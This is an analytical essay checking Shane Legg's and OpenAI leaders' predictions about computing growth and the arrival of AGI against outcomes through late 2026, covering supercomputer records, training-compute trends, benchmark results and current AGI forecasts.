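| Seeking Cerebras and a for-profit structure, 2017 | Soon enough to plan for | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing Musk's terms, 2017 | Possibly within several years | No | No, but fear of one person's control |
| Musk's departure, 2018 | No | Partly | Yes |
| Promising to assist another project, 2018 | Only a two-year forecast | No | Concern about a race |
| Creating the capped-profit company, 2019 | Mainly to attract investors | Yes | Partly |

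No decision in the table depended on a particular year, except perhaps Thiel's investment. The others would probably have been the same if Legg had said 2035 instead of 2025.

The timing of the decisions also suggests that the forecast date was not their main cause. Legg's forecast barely changed for more than a decade, so it can't by itself explain a sudden change in behaviour. DeepMind's biggest reorganisation came in 2023, when Google merged it with Google Brain. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepMind had not worried much about OpenAI until ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, became a sensation. Hassabis then told him, "this is war".

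The evidence that beliefs about computing changed OpenAI's plans is stronger. OpenAI's goal, leaders and main rival stayed the same between early 2016 and mid-2017. The main change was that Sutskever came to believe that large experiments mattered more than anything else, and within weeks OpenAI was looking for a chip company and a way to attract investors. The comparison is imperfect because the Dota 2 results were also improving and the founders had begun to think about their own financial return, but neither explains why they wanted Cerebras.

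Legg's forecast may still have influenced OpenAI indirectly. It helped bring him into AI research and probably helped DeepMind get its first money from Thiel. Google then bought DeepMind, and a year later Altman proposed a laboratory so that somebody other than Google would build AGI first.

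## Whether computing power grew as predicted

Legg and OpenAI's leaders all based their forecasts on computing power growing quickly. They gave figures for that growth, and most of the dates they forecast for it have now passed.

| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2009: fastest supercomputer at 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 | 4.4 × 10^17 in November 2020; 1.1 × 10^18 in May 2022 | 2.3 times too high, or about 17 months late |
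| Legg, 2009: 10^20 FLOPS before 2030 | 2.2 × 10^18 on LINPACK in November 2026; about 1.5 × 10^21 in low-precision arithmetic | 45 times short with three years left, or already exceeded 15-fold |
| Legg, 2009: petaflop desktops widely available by the early 2020s | About 1.7 × 10^14 FLOPS for a PC with two top graphics cards | 6 times too high |
| Sutskever, 2017: deep learning hardware ten times faster every year for four or five years | Chips about ten times faster in five years | 10,000 times too high over five years |
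| Brockman, 2018: training compute keeps doubling every 3.5 months for five years | About 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, instead of 2 × 10^28 | 1,000 times too high |
| Carey, 2018: that trend can last at most 3.5 to 10 years | It stalled at about the time he wrote | Correct, with a very loose limit |

### Legg's supercomputers

The fastest computer of 2020, Fugaku in Kobe, Japan, reached a LINPACK score of 442 petaflops that November, according to RIKEN (2020), the research institute that runs it. This was 44% of what Legg had forecast. The first machine to pass an exaflop was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, reported Frontier's score of 1.102 exaflops in *ORNL’s Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022). Legg's forecast, made 11 years ahead, was too high by a little over one doubling, which is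 a good result.

Legg's forecast for the 2020s has so far been much less accurate on the same measure. TOP500's *November 2020* (2020) described "a flattening performance growth curve", with fewer new machines than on any list since the project began in 1993. In June 2026 a Chinese machine called LineShine ranked first at 2.198 exaflops, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026). That is five times Fugaku's score five and a half years earlier, so the top score doubled every 29 months, while his forecast required a doubling about every 18 months.

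LineShine still held the record in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The record would now have to double about every seven months to reach 10^20 FLOPS before 2030. If it kept growing at the pace it has since Fugaku, it would reach that level around 2039.

Legg may have expected it even sooner when he spoke at the Singularity Summit. SmartData Collective reported from his talk that the most powerful machines would reach 10^20 calculations a second within 15 years, by 2025, if exponential growth continued. The LINPACK record at the end of 2025 was 1.8 × 10^18 calculations a second (1.8 exaflops), about 1/55 of that speed.

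### Why the verdict on 10^20 depends on the measure

LINPACK requires 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Simulations of weather or explosions need that precision because small errors build up. Neural networks can learn with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, and a chip designed for these smaller numbers can do far more operations each second.

Lux, a new American government machine, is 63 times faster with 8-bit numbers than with 64-bit numbers, and 126 times faster with 4-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives its speed as 317 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, 20 exaflops with 8-bit numbers and 40 exaflops with 4-bit numbers. LineShine gains much less because it has no chips specialised for low-precision arithmetic. It reached 7.92 exaflops on a test that allows mixed precision, only 3.6 times its LINPACK score.

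The largest AI clusters consist almost entirely of such chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the computing used for AI, the largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Its capacity equals about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that became a standard unit for AI computing. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers:

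1.5 million × 10^15 = 1.5 × 10^21 FLOPS

This is 15 times Legg's figure, more than three years before his deadline. It is a theoretical peak, whereas LINPACK measures the speed a machine achieves on one problem, but a training run using only 40% of the peak would still reach 6 × 10^20 FLOPS. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak of 10^20, and xAI, Musk's AI company, reportedly used about that many to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. By this measure, even the Singularity Summit date was about right.

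Legg's 10^20 forecast is a probable miss on LINPACK, the benchmark he plotted. It was too cautious on low-precision speed, which is the better measure because he was trying to work out what computing power AGI researchers would be able to use.

LINPACK scores are also becoming a poorer guide to where the hardware is. Companies can choose to enter their AI clusters, as Microsoft did with Eagle, a cloud system with H100 chips that ranked seventh on the June 2026 list, but Colossus 2 is not in the top ten. The November list had only 27 new machines, even fewer than in 2020. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes the project's explanation that growth has moved to "AI factories", with five American companies owning an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

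Whether desktops reached a petaflop also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg started from a PC with two high-end graphics cards that ran at 10^13 FLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rates its RTX 4090, the fastest consumer card of 2022, at about 83 teraflops at that precision, so two of them reach 1.7 × 10^14 FLOPS, a sixth of a petaflop. The same pair exceeds a petaflop with 8-bit numbers, but few people owned a PC like that, so the prediction that petaflop desktops would be "widely available" fails at either precision.

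In the Halloween scenario that Wood recorded, a promising program moves from a petaflop desktop to a supercomputer 1,000 times as fast. The gap is now much wider. A PC with two RTX 4090s is slower than a single H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so Colossus 2 is more than 1.5 million times as fast as that PC.

### How far OpenAI's trend fell short

Brockman's forecast to Congress implied a training run of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP by mid-2023, starting from AlphaGo Zero's 1.6 × 10^23. The largest known training run by then was for OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, and took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest run had grown about 125-fold, rather than the roughly 125,000-fold growth his forecast implied.

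The GPT-4 figure comes from outsiders, but OpenAI's own method from 2018 reproduces it. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggests that OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each can do about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If we assume that training used 33% of that, as OpenAI did for AlexNet:

25,000 × 3.1 × 10^14 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

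An error of two or three times in this estimate would hardly matter when the forecast was 1,000 times too high.

Sutskever's forecast was less accurate if he meant individual chips. Nvidia's V100, its leading AI chip of 2017, did about 10^14 operations a second, and the H100 of 2022 did about 10^15. Speed rose about tenfold in five years, but he had expected it to rise tenfold every year. He may have been counting larger clusters as well as faster chips.

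### The standstill

The rapid growth in computing used for the largest AI training runs stopped soon after OpenAI measured it. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much computing as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. In November 2019, OpenAI still thought it was hard to be confident that the rapid growth would stop, even though in two years no published run had clearly used more computing than AlphaGo Zero.

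Lyzhov counted about ten doublings in the three years before 2018 and less than one in the next three. Readers disputed some of his estimates. An earlier calculation had given 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which would have kept the trend roughly on track. Lyzhov used DeepMind's later paper and got 2 × 10^23. Another reader said Lyzhov had mixed up chips and circuit boards, and lowered the total to 6 × 10^22. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40, enough to decide whether the trend had continued into 2019. But nobody in the discussion identified a training run large enough to have kept it going until 2021.

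The standstill was partly due to cost. GPT-3 may have cost $5 million to $12 million to train. Lyzhov thought a run large enough to stay on the trend would need about 100 times as much computing and cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. His own count implies a wider gap, since ten more doublings would have produced a run nearly 700 times as large as GPT-3.

Carey had warned that cost would end the trend, and he was right that it would end well before his limits. But laboratories stopped at around $10 million, far below the $20 billion he had allowed for a very rich company, even though they could have spent much more. One reader of Lyzhov's post argued that a larger model had to either earn revenue or answer a research question that required the extra size. Another relayed a suggestion that chip market disruptions were partly responsible and might be temporary.

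### Slower growth rates

Later studies with more data found slower growth than OpenAI had:

| Source | What it covers | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 systems, mostly very large for their time | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 91 milestone systems | 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 unusually large systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
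| Epoch AI | Leading language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |
| Calculated from two records | AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 | 2017–2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |

The 5.7-month figure covers four more years than OpenAI's and includes many more systems of ordinary size. But Sevilla and colleagues thought the main problem was that OpenAI assumed a single trend. In their data, most systems followed one trend from 2010 to 2022, with training compute doubling every five to six months. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, a few companies with large budgets began training systems that used 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI's trend line began among the ordinary systems and ended among the very large ones, so OpenAI counted a single jump in spending as part of steady growth.

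This explanation fits the standstill well, because a jump doesn't have to repeat, but it is less certain than it appears in the table. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that selected the same ones, and said they were not confident in the distinction. When they instead used only systems that set a new record, they found that training compute had doubled every 8.5 months since 2016, or every 7.5 months without the two largest AlphaGo programs.

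Growth has since recovered. Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year has a 90% range of four to six, so even the top of the range is about half of OpenAI's rate. The estimate also covers only the period since 2020, which leaves out most of the standstill. The record for the largest training run has doubled about every eight months since AlphaGo Zero. If runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest will reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in late 2027, more than four years later than Brockman's forecast implied.

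### When training reached a human childhood

Carey's milestone of 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, the computing that a brain running at 10^18 FLOPS would do in 18 years, can be dated fairly clearly to around July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train the model, 12% less than the milestone. Growth at the current rate would close that gap in about a month.

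In July 2018, Carey calculated that the largest training runs would reach this point within three and a half years if OpenAI's trend held, but they took seven. The delay made the run much cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million. The same amount of computing would have cost over $9 billion at the price implied by Carey's estimate of roughly $3 million for AlphaGo Zero's final run.

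The date moves a great deal with the brain estimate:

| Brain estimate | Computing in a childhood, in FLOP | First known to be reached |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 3 × 10^13 FLOPS | 1.7 × 10^22 | By 2017 |
| Carlsmith, 10^15 | 5.7 × 10^23 | By early 2022 |
| Kurzweil, 2 × 10^16 | 1.1 × 10^25 | By March 2023, with GPT-4 |
| Carey's neuron calculation, corrected, 1.2 × 10^17 | 6.8 × 10^25 | By February 2025, with Grok 3 |
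| AI Impacts median, 10^18 | 5.7 × 10^26 | About July 2025, with Grok 4 |
| The same median, for 300 years of practice | 9.5 × 10^27 | Not yet known; mid-2027 at the current rate |

The Grok 3 date comes from a separate analysis by Epoch AI, which identified Grok 3 as the first model in its data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Any of the true dates could be earlier if a developer kept a larger training run secret.

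Secrecy is making training compute harder to estimate. Epoch AI grades its estimates by confidence and labels the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative", with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. For the smaller Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the top of the range is nine times the bottom. Compute for the closed models of 2026 is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI's November dashboard gives a growth rate but lists no training run larger than Grok 4's. Informal guesses are that Anthropic's Mythos used around 10^27 FLOP, based largely on how many chips the company is thought to have.

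If the largest training runs had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, they would have reached about 4 × 10^27 operations by November 2026. Either growth has slowed, the guesses are too low, or somebody has trained a larger model without outsiders noticing. Forecasters considered a lower threshold uncertain in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) whether any run would reach 10^27 operations before June 2027.

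A laboratory has good reasons not to put as many chips as it can into one training run. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000. Using close to half of them for three months would be "pretty irresponsible", he said, because OpenAI needs them to serve customers and run experiments. Serving customers uses chips that OpenAI had counted in 2018 as a reserve for training.

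The largest training run has also become a worse measure of a laboratory's total computing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final training than for that of GPT-4.5, the model before it. But counting experiments, it probably used more to develop GPT-5, since its projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Where the growth came from

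A comparison of AlexNet with GPT-4 separates the sources of growth over about a decade:

| | AlexNet, 2012 | GPT-4, 2023 | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 25,000 | 12,500 times | 13.6 |
| Peak speed of each chip, in FLOPS | 1.58 × 10^12 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 200 times | 7.6 |
| Days of training | 5.5 | About 95 | 17 times | 4.1 |
| Training compute, in FLOP | 5 × 10^17 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 42 million times | 25.3 |

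More than half the doublings came from using more chips. Less than a third came from faster chips, and some of that was due to switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The calculation assumes both runs used 33% of peak speed.

Longer training runs have contributed more to the growth in training compute in recent years. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and accounts for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. This trend can't last much longer. A run longer than about nine months is probably a waste, because a laboratory that starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027.

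According to Epoch AI's dashboard, training compute grows fivefold a year while its cost grows 3.5-fold, so each dollar buys only about 1.4 times as much computing as the year before. Nearly four-fifths of the recent doublings therefore come from higher spending, which pays for the extra chips and longer runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. In 2017, Sutskever thought that less than $10 billion of hardware could be enough to build AGI.

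Legg's supercomputer curve reflects faster chips, larger machines, and government and company spending on them. It leaves out longer training runs, because LINPACK measures speed rather than total computation, and it misses the gains from less precise arithmetic. It also could not account for companies later spending far more on AI clusters than governments had ever spent on supercomputers. OpenAI's trend includes all of these factors but combines them in one number.

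Legg's curve was a better guide to the computing used in the largest training runs than tenfold growth a year, although he did not intend it as one. His forecast implied a machine of about 2 × 10^18 FLOPS in mid-2022. In 95 days it would have done 1.6 × 10^25 operations, close to the estimate for GPT-4. The match was partly luck, because supercomputers fell behind his curve while a lower cost per operation and larger budgets made up the difference. For mid-2025, the same calculation gives 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about an eighth of Grok 4's training compute. Tenfold growth a year from AlphaGo Zero would have given 9 × 10^30 operations, 18,000 times as many as Grok 4 used.

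## Whether human-level AI is arriving on time

Most of the computing power that Legg expected has arrived. It is harder to say whether human-level AI is arriving with it, because people disagree about what counts as human-level. But in 2011 Legg also made two smaller predictions that are easier to check.

### Proto-AGI by 2019

Legg expected that by the end of 2019 there would be an impressive proto-AGI, a single system with basic learned vision, hearing, movement control and language. Nobody had built one by then, though researchers had versions of these abilities in separate networks. In 2019 OpenAI had a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube, and a language model, GPT-2, that could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026.

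DeepMind came closest in May 2022 with Gato, which it described in *A Generalist Agent*. Gato is a single network with 1.2 billion weights, trained on 604 tasks. It converts words, patches of pictures, joint angles and button presses into one sequence of tokens and learns to predict what an expert would do next. With the same weights, it could play Atari games, caption photographs, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

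Gato came about two and a half years late and could not process audio. It was also weak at solving simple new problems, the last part of Legg's description. DeepMind kept four tasks out of Gato's training, then gave it a few demonstrations of each. On one of them, the Atari game Boxing, its earlier training gave it no advantage over a network trained from scratch.

One defence of the prediction is that somebody could have built such a system by 2019 but nobody tried very hard. The computing power was certainly available. A network like Gato needs about six operations for each weight and each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass:

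1 million training steps × 512 sequences × 1,024 tokens = 5.2 × 10^11 tokens

6 × 1.2 billion weights × 5.2 × 10^11 tokens = 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about a fortieth of what DeepMind had used for AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The transformer, the network design that Gato uses, was also published that year, so the defence is plausible. But Legg predicted that he would see a proto-AGI, not just that one would be possible, so his prediction was wrong as worded.

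### Learning to play many games

In the same year, an interviewer on LessWrong asked Legg what milestone would indicate that human-level AI was within five years. Legg answered that we would be "getting close" when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw input, as a person does from a screen, and apply its understanding of one game to another.

DeepMind managed the first half fairly quickly. By 2015 its DQN program had learned to play 49 Atari games from screen pixels, and in 2020 Agent57 beat a standard human score on all 57 games in the usual set. But both programs started each game with a fresh network, so they transferred nothing they had learned from one game to another.

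The second half took longer. In 2024 DeepMind's SIMA followed short written instructions in nine commercial video games, seeing only the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. When DeepMind left one game out of the training, SIMA did nearly as well on it, on average, as a version trained only on that game. This is transfer between games, although the instructions were for simple actions that take a few seconds, such as climbing a ladder.

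ARC-AGI-3, a newer test, comes closer to what Legg described. It is a collection of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best score among leading models was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September.

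The foundation also tested Astra with software that OpenAI designed to manage what the model remembers during a game, and the score rose to 99.9%. The increase shows that much of the remaining difficulty was in keeping track of a long game rather than understanding it. The score without this software is the fairer comparison with other models.

Legg's five years end in early 2029 if SIMA met his milestone, or in September 2031 if Astra was the first to meet it. Both dates are compatible with his forecast, but he defined the milestone too loosely for anyone to tell when the five years began.

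### Where the algorithms came from

In 2009 Legg thought neuroscientists would understand the brain's reward system within ten years, and that this would help researchers build an AGI. Some of the best-known later work went from AI to neuroscience instead. In 2017 DeepMind researchers improved their game-playing programs by having them predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. In 2020 DeepMind and Harvard researchers found signs of the same method in the dopamine cells of mice, where the cells' activity was consistent with a range of reward predictions, some higher than others.

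80,000 Hours lists four drivers of recent progress:

- training ever larger models to predict text and other data
- reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers
- letting models think for longer
- software that helps them complete tasks with many steps.

Reinforcement learning came partly from older work in animal psychology, but programmers had been using it since the 1980s. The other techniques draw little or nothing from discoveries made about the brain since 2009.

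Legg's guess about machine learning was much better. He expected it to produce powerful "hierarchical temporal generative models" within ten years. The phrase fits language models well, since they have many layers, work through a sequence in order and generate likely continuations. GPT-2 appeared in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Legg had correctly described what the missing part would do, but he didn't know how anyone would make it, and none of the candidates he listed in 2009 led directly to these models.

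His older argument, that during the 2020s models would train on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, has also done well. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 130 million by the age of 18. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on more than a thousand times as many in 2020. (Counting everything a child sees would narrow this gap and perhaps reverse it.)

Legg was wrong, however, that computing power was no longer the obstacle. According to 80,000 Hours, the computing power used to train AI models has grown more than fourfold a year, while algorithms have become three times as efficient each year. Together these give 12-fold annual growth, of which computing power accounts for a little over half on a logarithmic scale. A laboratory with 2009 hardware and today's algorithms could not have trained any of the systems that now make Legg's date look plausible. Sutskever's 2017 view that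 no amount of cleverness would make up for slow computers has held up better.

### What Legg forecasts now

In December 2025 Legg restated his forecast as a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. By his estimate, full AGI would follow three to six years after minimal AGI, so between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028.

He also proposed a test, which The Decoder summarises. A system would first have to pass a large set of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Teams of people would then spend months looking for weak points, with access to every detail of the system, and it would pass only if they found none. In 2023, when Patel suggested the video game Minecraft as a test, Legg answered that no single task would do, because he would need to check that a system "didn't have a gap", as IBTimes UK reported.

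This test is hard to pass, despite the word "minimal". If a system does each of 1,000 ordinary tasks correctly 99.9% of the time, and its failures are independent, its chance of making no mistakes is 0.999^1000, or 37%. At 99% on each task, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. Most people would fail too, so Legg presumably means a persistent inability rather than an occasional slip, but the testers would have to distinguish the two. The search also takes months, so a system that qualifies in late 2028 might not pass until 2029.

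Minimal AGI may be an easier target than the "roughly human level" of Legg's 2009 forecast. The old phrase could mean the same thing, since an ordinary person is as good a standard of human level as any. But CNA reports that Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, and many readers in 2009 would have assumed something equally broad. If Legg originally meant full AGI, the middle of his forecast has moved from late 2026 to somewhere between 2031 and 2034, a delay of about five to eight years that could be easy to miss under the new definition. His 2009 post doesn't make clear which he meant, so anyone who scores his forecast should say which target they are using.

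Legg seems to have become more confident since September 2026, when he launched an institute to study the deployment of AGI. Inc. Russia links the rise in his probability of AGI by 2028, from 50% to 65%, to a run of scientific results in late November. A rise of that size makes sense if he thinks those results were almost twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2028 than if it doesn't. But the results were in mathematics and theoretical physics, which most people can't do at all, so they are weak evidence about minimal AGI.

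### The systems of late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. For coding, machine learning and security tasks, that length doubled every seven months before 2024 and now doubles every four, according to 80,000 Hours. If it keeps doubling every four months for two more years, models will complete tasks 64 times as long as today's.

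The measurements are becoming less certain as the tasks get longer. In January, METR (2026) noted that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people.

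The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even the results on long tasks are misleading. Tests need answers that a program can mark, so they favour tidy tasks over the messier ones in everyday work. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. From June to October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the test results would suggest. This is some of the best evidence on the sceptical side because it comes from companies that would like the opposite to be true. But staff choose which tasks to hand over, and if they choose harder ones as the models improve, the figures will understate the improvement.

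AI has progressed much faster in mathematics than almost anyone expected. Epoch AI designed its FrontierMath Tier 4 problems to remain too hard for AI, but GPT-6 Astra had solved essentially all of them a little over a year after their release. The 80,000 Hours article's author had forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Epoch AI has moved on to 50 problems that nobody had solved, and as of September it listed six as solved by AI.

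In October OpenAI published hundreds of new results, but warned that those without a machine-checked proof could contain errors. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had prepared with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to Inc. Russia, the proof originally ran to more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and passed a series of independent technical checks a week later. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not recognised it.

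Under Legg's definition, these successes matter less than the failures on easier tasks. He made this contrast in the December 2025 Google DeepMind podcast, observing that AI already speaks more languages than he does and is better at mathematics and physics problems. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists the shortcomings Hassabis still saw in April 2026: models don't keep learning from experience as people do, lose track of important information over long conversations, and make basic mistakes in logic. Newer models aren't better in every way either. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi thought that GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest leading model in early December, was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways.

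An ordinary person who starts an office job is better at it after six months because they remember what happened. Current models mostly can't learn this way unless somebody retrains them or gives them notes. The teams in Legg's test would find that gap on the first day, so late-2026 systems aren't minimal AGI. In September, Legg also called it premature to declare that AGI had arrived.

OpenAI's definition requires highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. AI companies do best at AI research, the part of that work they know best. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an 11-week investigation, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives its main figures. The scores of Anthropic's models on a broad index of tests have risen 1.9 times as fast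 since October 2025 as they did before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. But human researchers were still in charge and mostly used the models as assistants.

Anthropic's staff reported that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true of all their work, progress should have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Either people overestimate how much AI helps them, or something else, such as waiting for experiments to finish, now limits the pace. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

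AI's effect on the wider economy is still small. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue from leading AI models at over $100 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of world output. Revenue understates the value of the work, because AI companies charge much less than a person would for the same work. But even if the work were worth 20 times its price, it would come to about 2% of world output. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in a 2026 study that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, so much of the extra activity did not become finished products. On this evidence, OpenAI's definition is further from being met than Legg's.

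### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

By mid-September 2026, executives at both Nvidia and OpenAI had claimed that AGI was already here, according to CNA. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had made the claim earlier that year, using a very modest standard. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* explains that he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth $1 billion. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, though building a company like Nvidia is the sort of work that counts under OpenAI's definition of AGI.

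Brockman took a middle position in the same article. He thought OpenAI was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He said it would still be uneven but good enough at almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. His description is close to minimal AGI. It omits the word "most" from OpenAI's definition and doesn't cover work that people do away from computers.

OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and some commentators took the 99.9% score as evidence of AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation explicitly declined to make that claim, and Gary Marcus denied that Astra was AGI. Marcus had already written in June, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, that AGI would not arrive this decade. He adopted a definition Hassabis had given in January, which requires a system to be able to do everything the human mind has ever done, including devising a theory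 like general relativity and inventing a new genre of art. Hassabis added physical skill, in which he thought robots were still well behind.

The two sides are mostly using different tests for human-level AI. Huang's agents would fail Legg's test, while Hassabis's is so strict that nearly every living person would fail it. Their one factual disagreement is about whether present methods will close the remaining gaps. Marcus thinks scaling up models is already bringing less improvement, and calls language models "deeply flawed imitators". He has been right that the models' unreliability is hard to fix. But he made similar arguments in 2018, and AI has since passed many of the limits critics of deep learning pointed to.

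### Current forecasts

Forecasts made in 2026 range over more than 20 years:

| Who and when | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, late 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% by 2028 |
| Hassabis, October | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| 80,000 Hours, October | Better than people at almost all cognitive tasks | More than 50% by 2035 |
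| Metaculus, July | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, April–May | Better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, April–May | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Marcus, June | AGI as Hassabis defined it | Not this decade |

The two latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. To count as AGI in this report, a system must be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so replacing the average accountant, lawyer and engineer would not be enough. The experts gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed by 2100. Their median date of 2050 assumes this happens, so they gave roughly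 a 40% chance of AGI by then.

The institute's forecast is very different from Legg's but doesn't directly contradict it, since someone could expect minimal AGI in 2028 and the institute's version decades later if they thought the last steps were hard. Legg evidently doesn't think so, because he expects full AGI within six years of minimal AGI. The panel answered before most of the year's results in mathematics, and the institute itself has said that, judging by recent test scores, its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

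At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. Eli Lifland, a member quoted in Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi puts the chance of such an AI by 2027 at under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. Three years is a large shift to base on one report, especially when the public can't see its best evidence.

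Hassabis's dates have moved even more. According to 80,000 Hours and Tom's Guide, in autumn 2024 he expected AGI in as little as ten years (about 2034), in January 2025 in three to five (2028 to 2030), in December 2025 in five to ten (2030 to 2035), and by October 2026 in two to three (2028 to 2029). He also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to get governments and economists to pay attention. Legg has kept the same date throughout, so his forecast is much easier to score.

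### Scoring a narrow forecast and a wide one

A fair comparison with other forecasters of the time needs a rule that rewards confidence when it is right and punishes it when it is wrong. The logarithmic score does this. It looks up the probability that a forecast gave to the year in which the event happened:

penalty = −log2(probability of that year)

A lower penalty is better, and each halving of the probability adds one point.

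We can use Legg's log-normal curve of December 2011 as the narrow forecast. The wide forecast can come from the AI researchers surveyed in the following years, whose 50% date was 2040. A log-normal curve starting in 2012, with a median wait of 28 years and a σ of 0.72, comes reasonably close to their 10%, 50% and 90% dates. Legg's answers in his 2011 interview lie between these two forecasts.

| Forecast | Chance given to 2028 | Penalty if AGI arrives in 2028 | Chance given to 2045 | Penalty if AGI arrives in 2045 |
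|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, December 2011 | 6.3% | 4.0 | 0.3% | 8.4 |
| Legg, 2011 interview | 3.4% | 4.9 | 1.0% | 6.6 |
| AI researchers | 2.6% | 5.3 | 1.6% | 6.0 |

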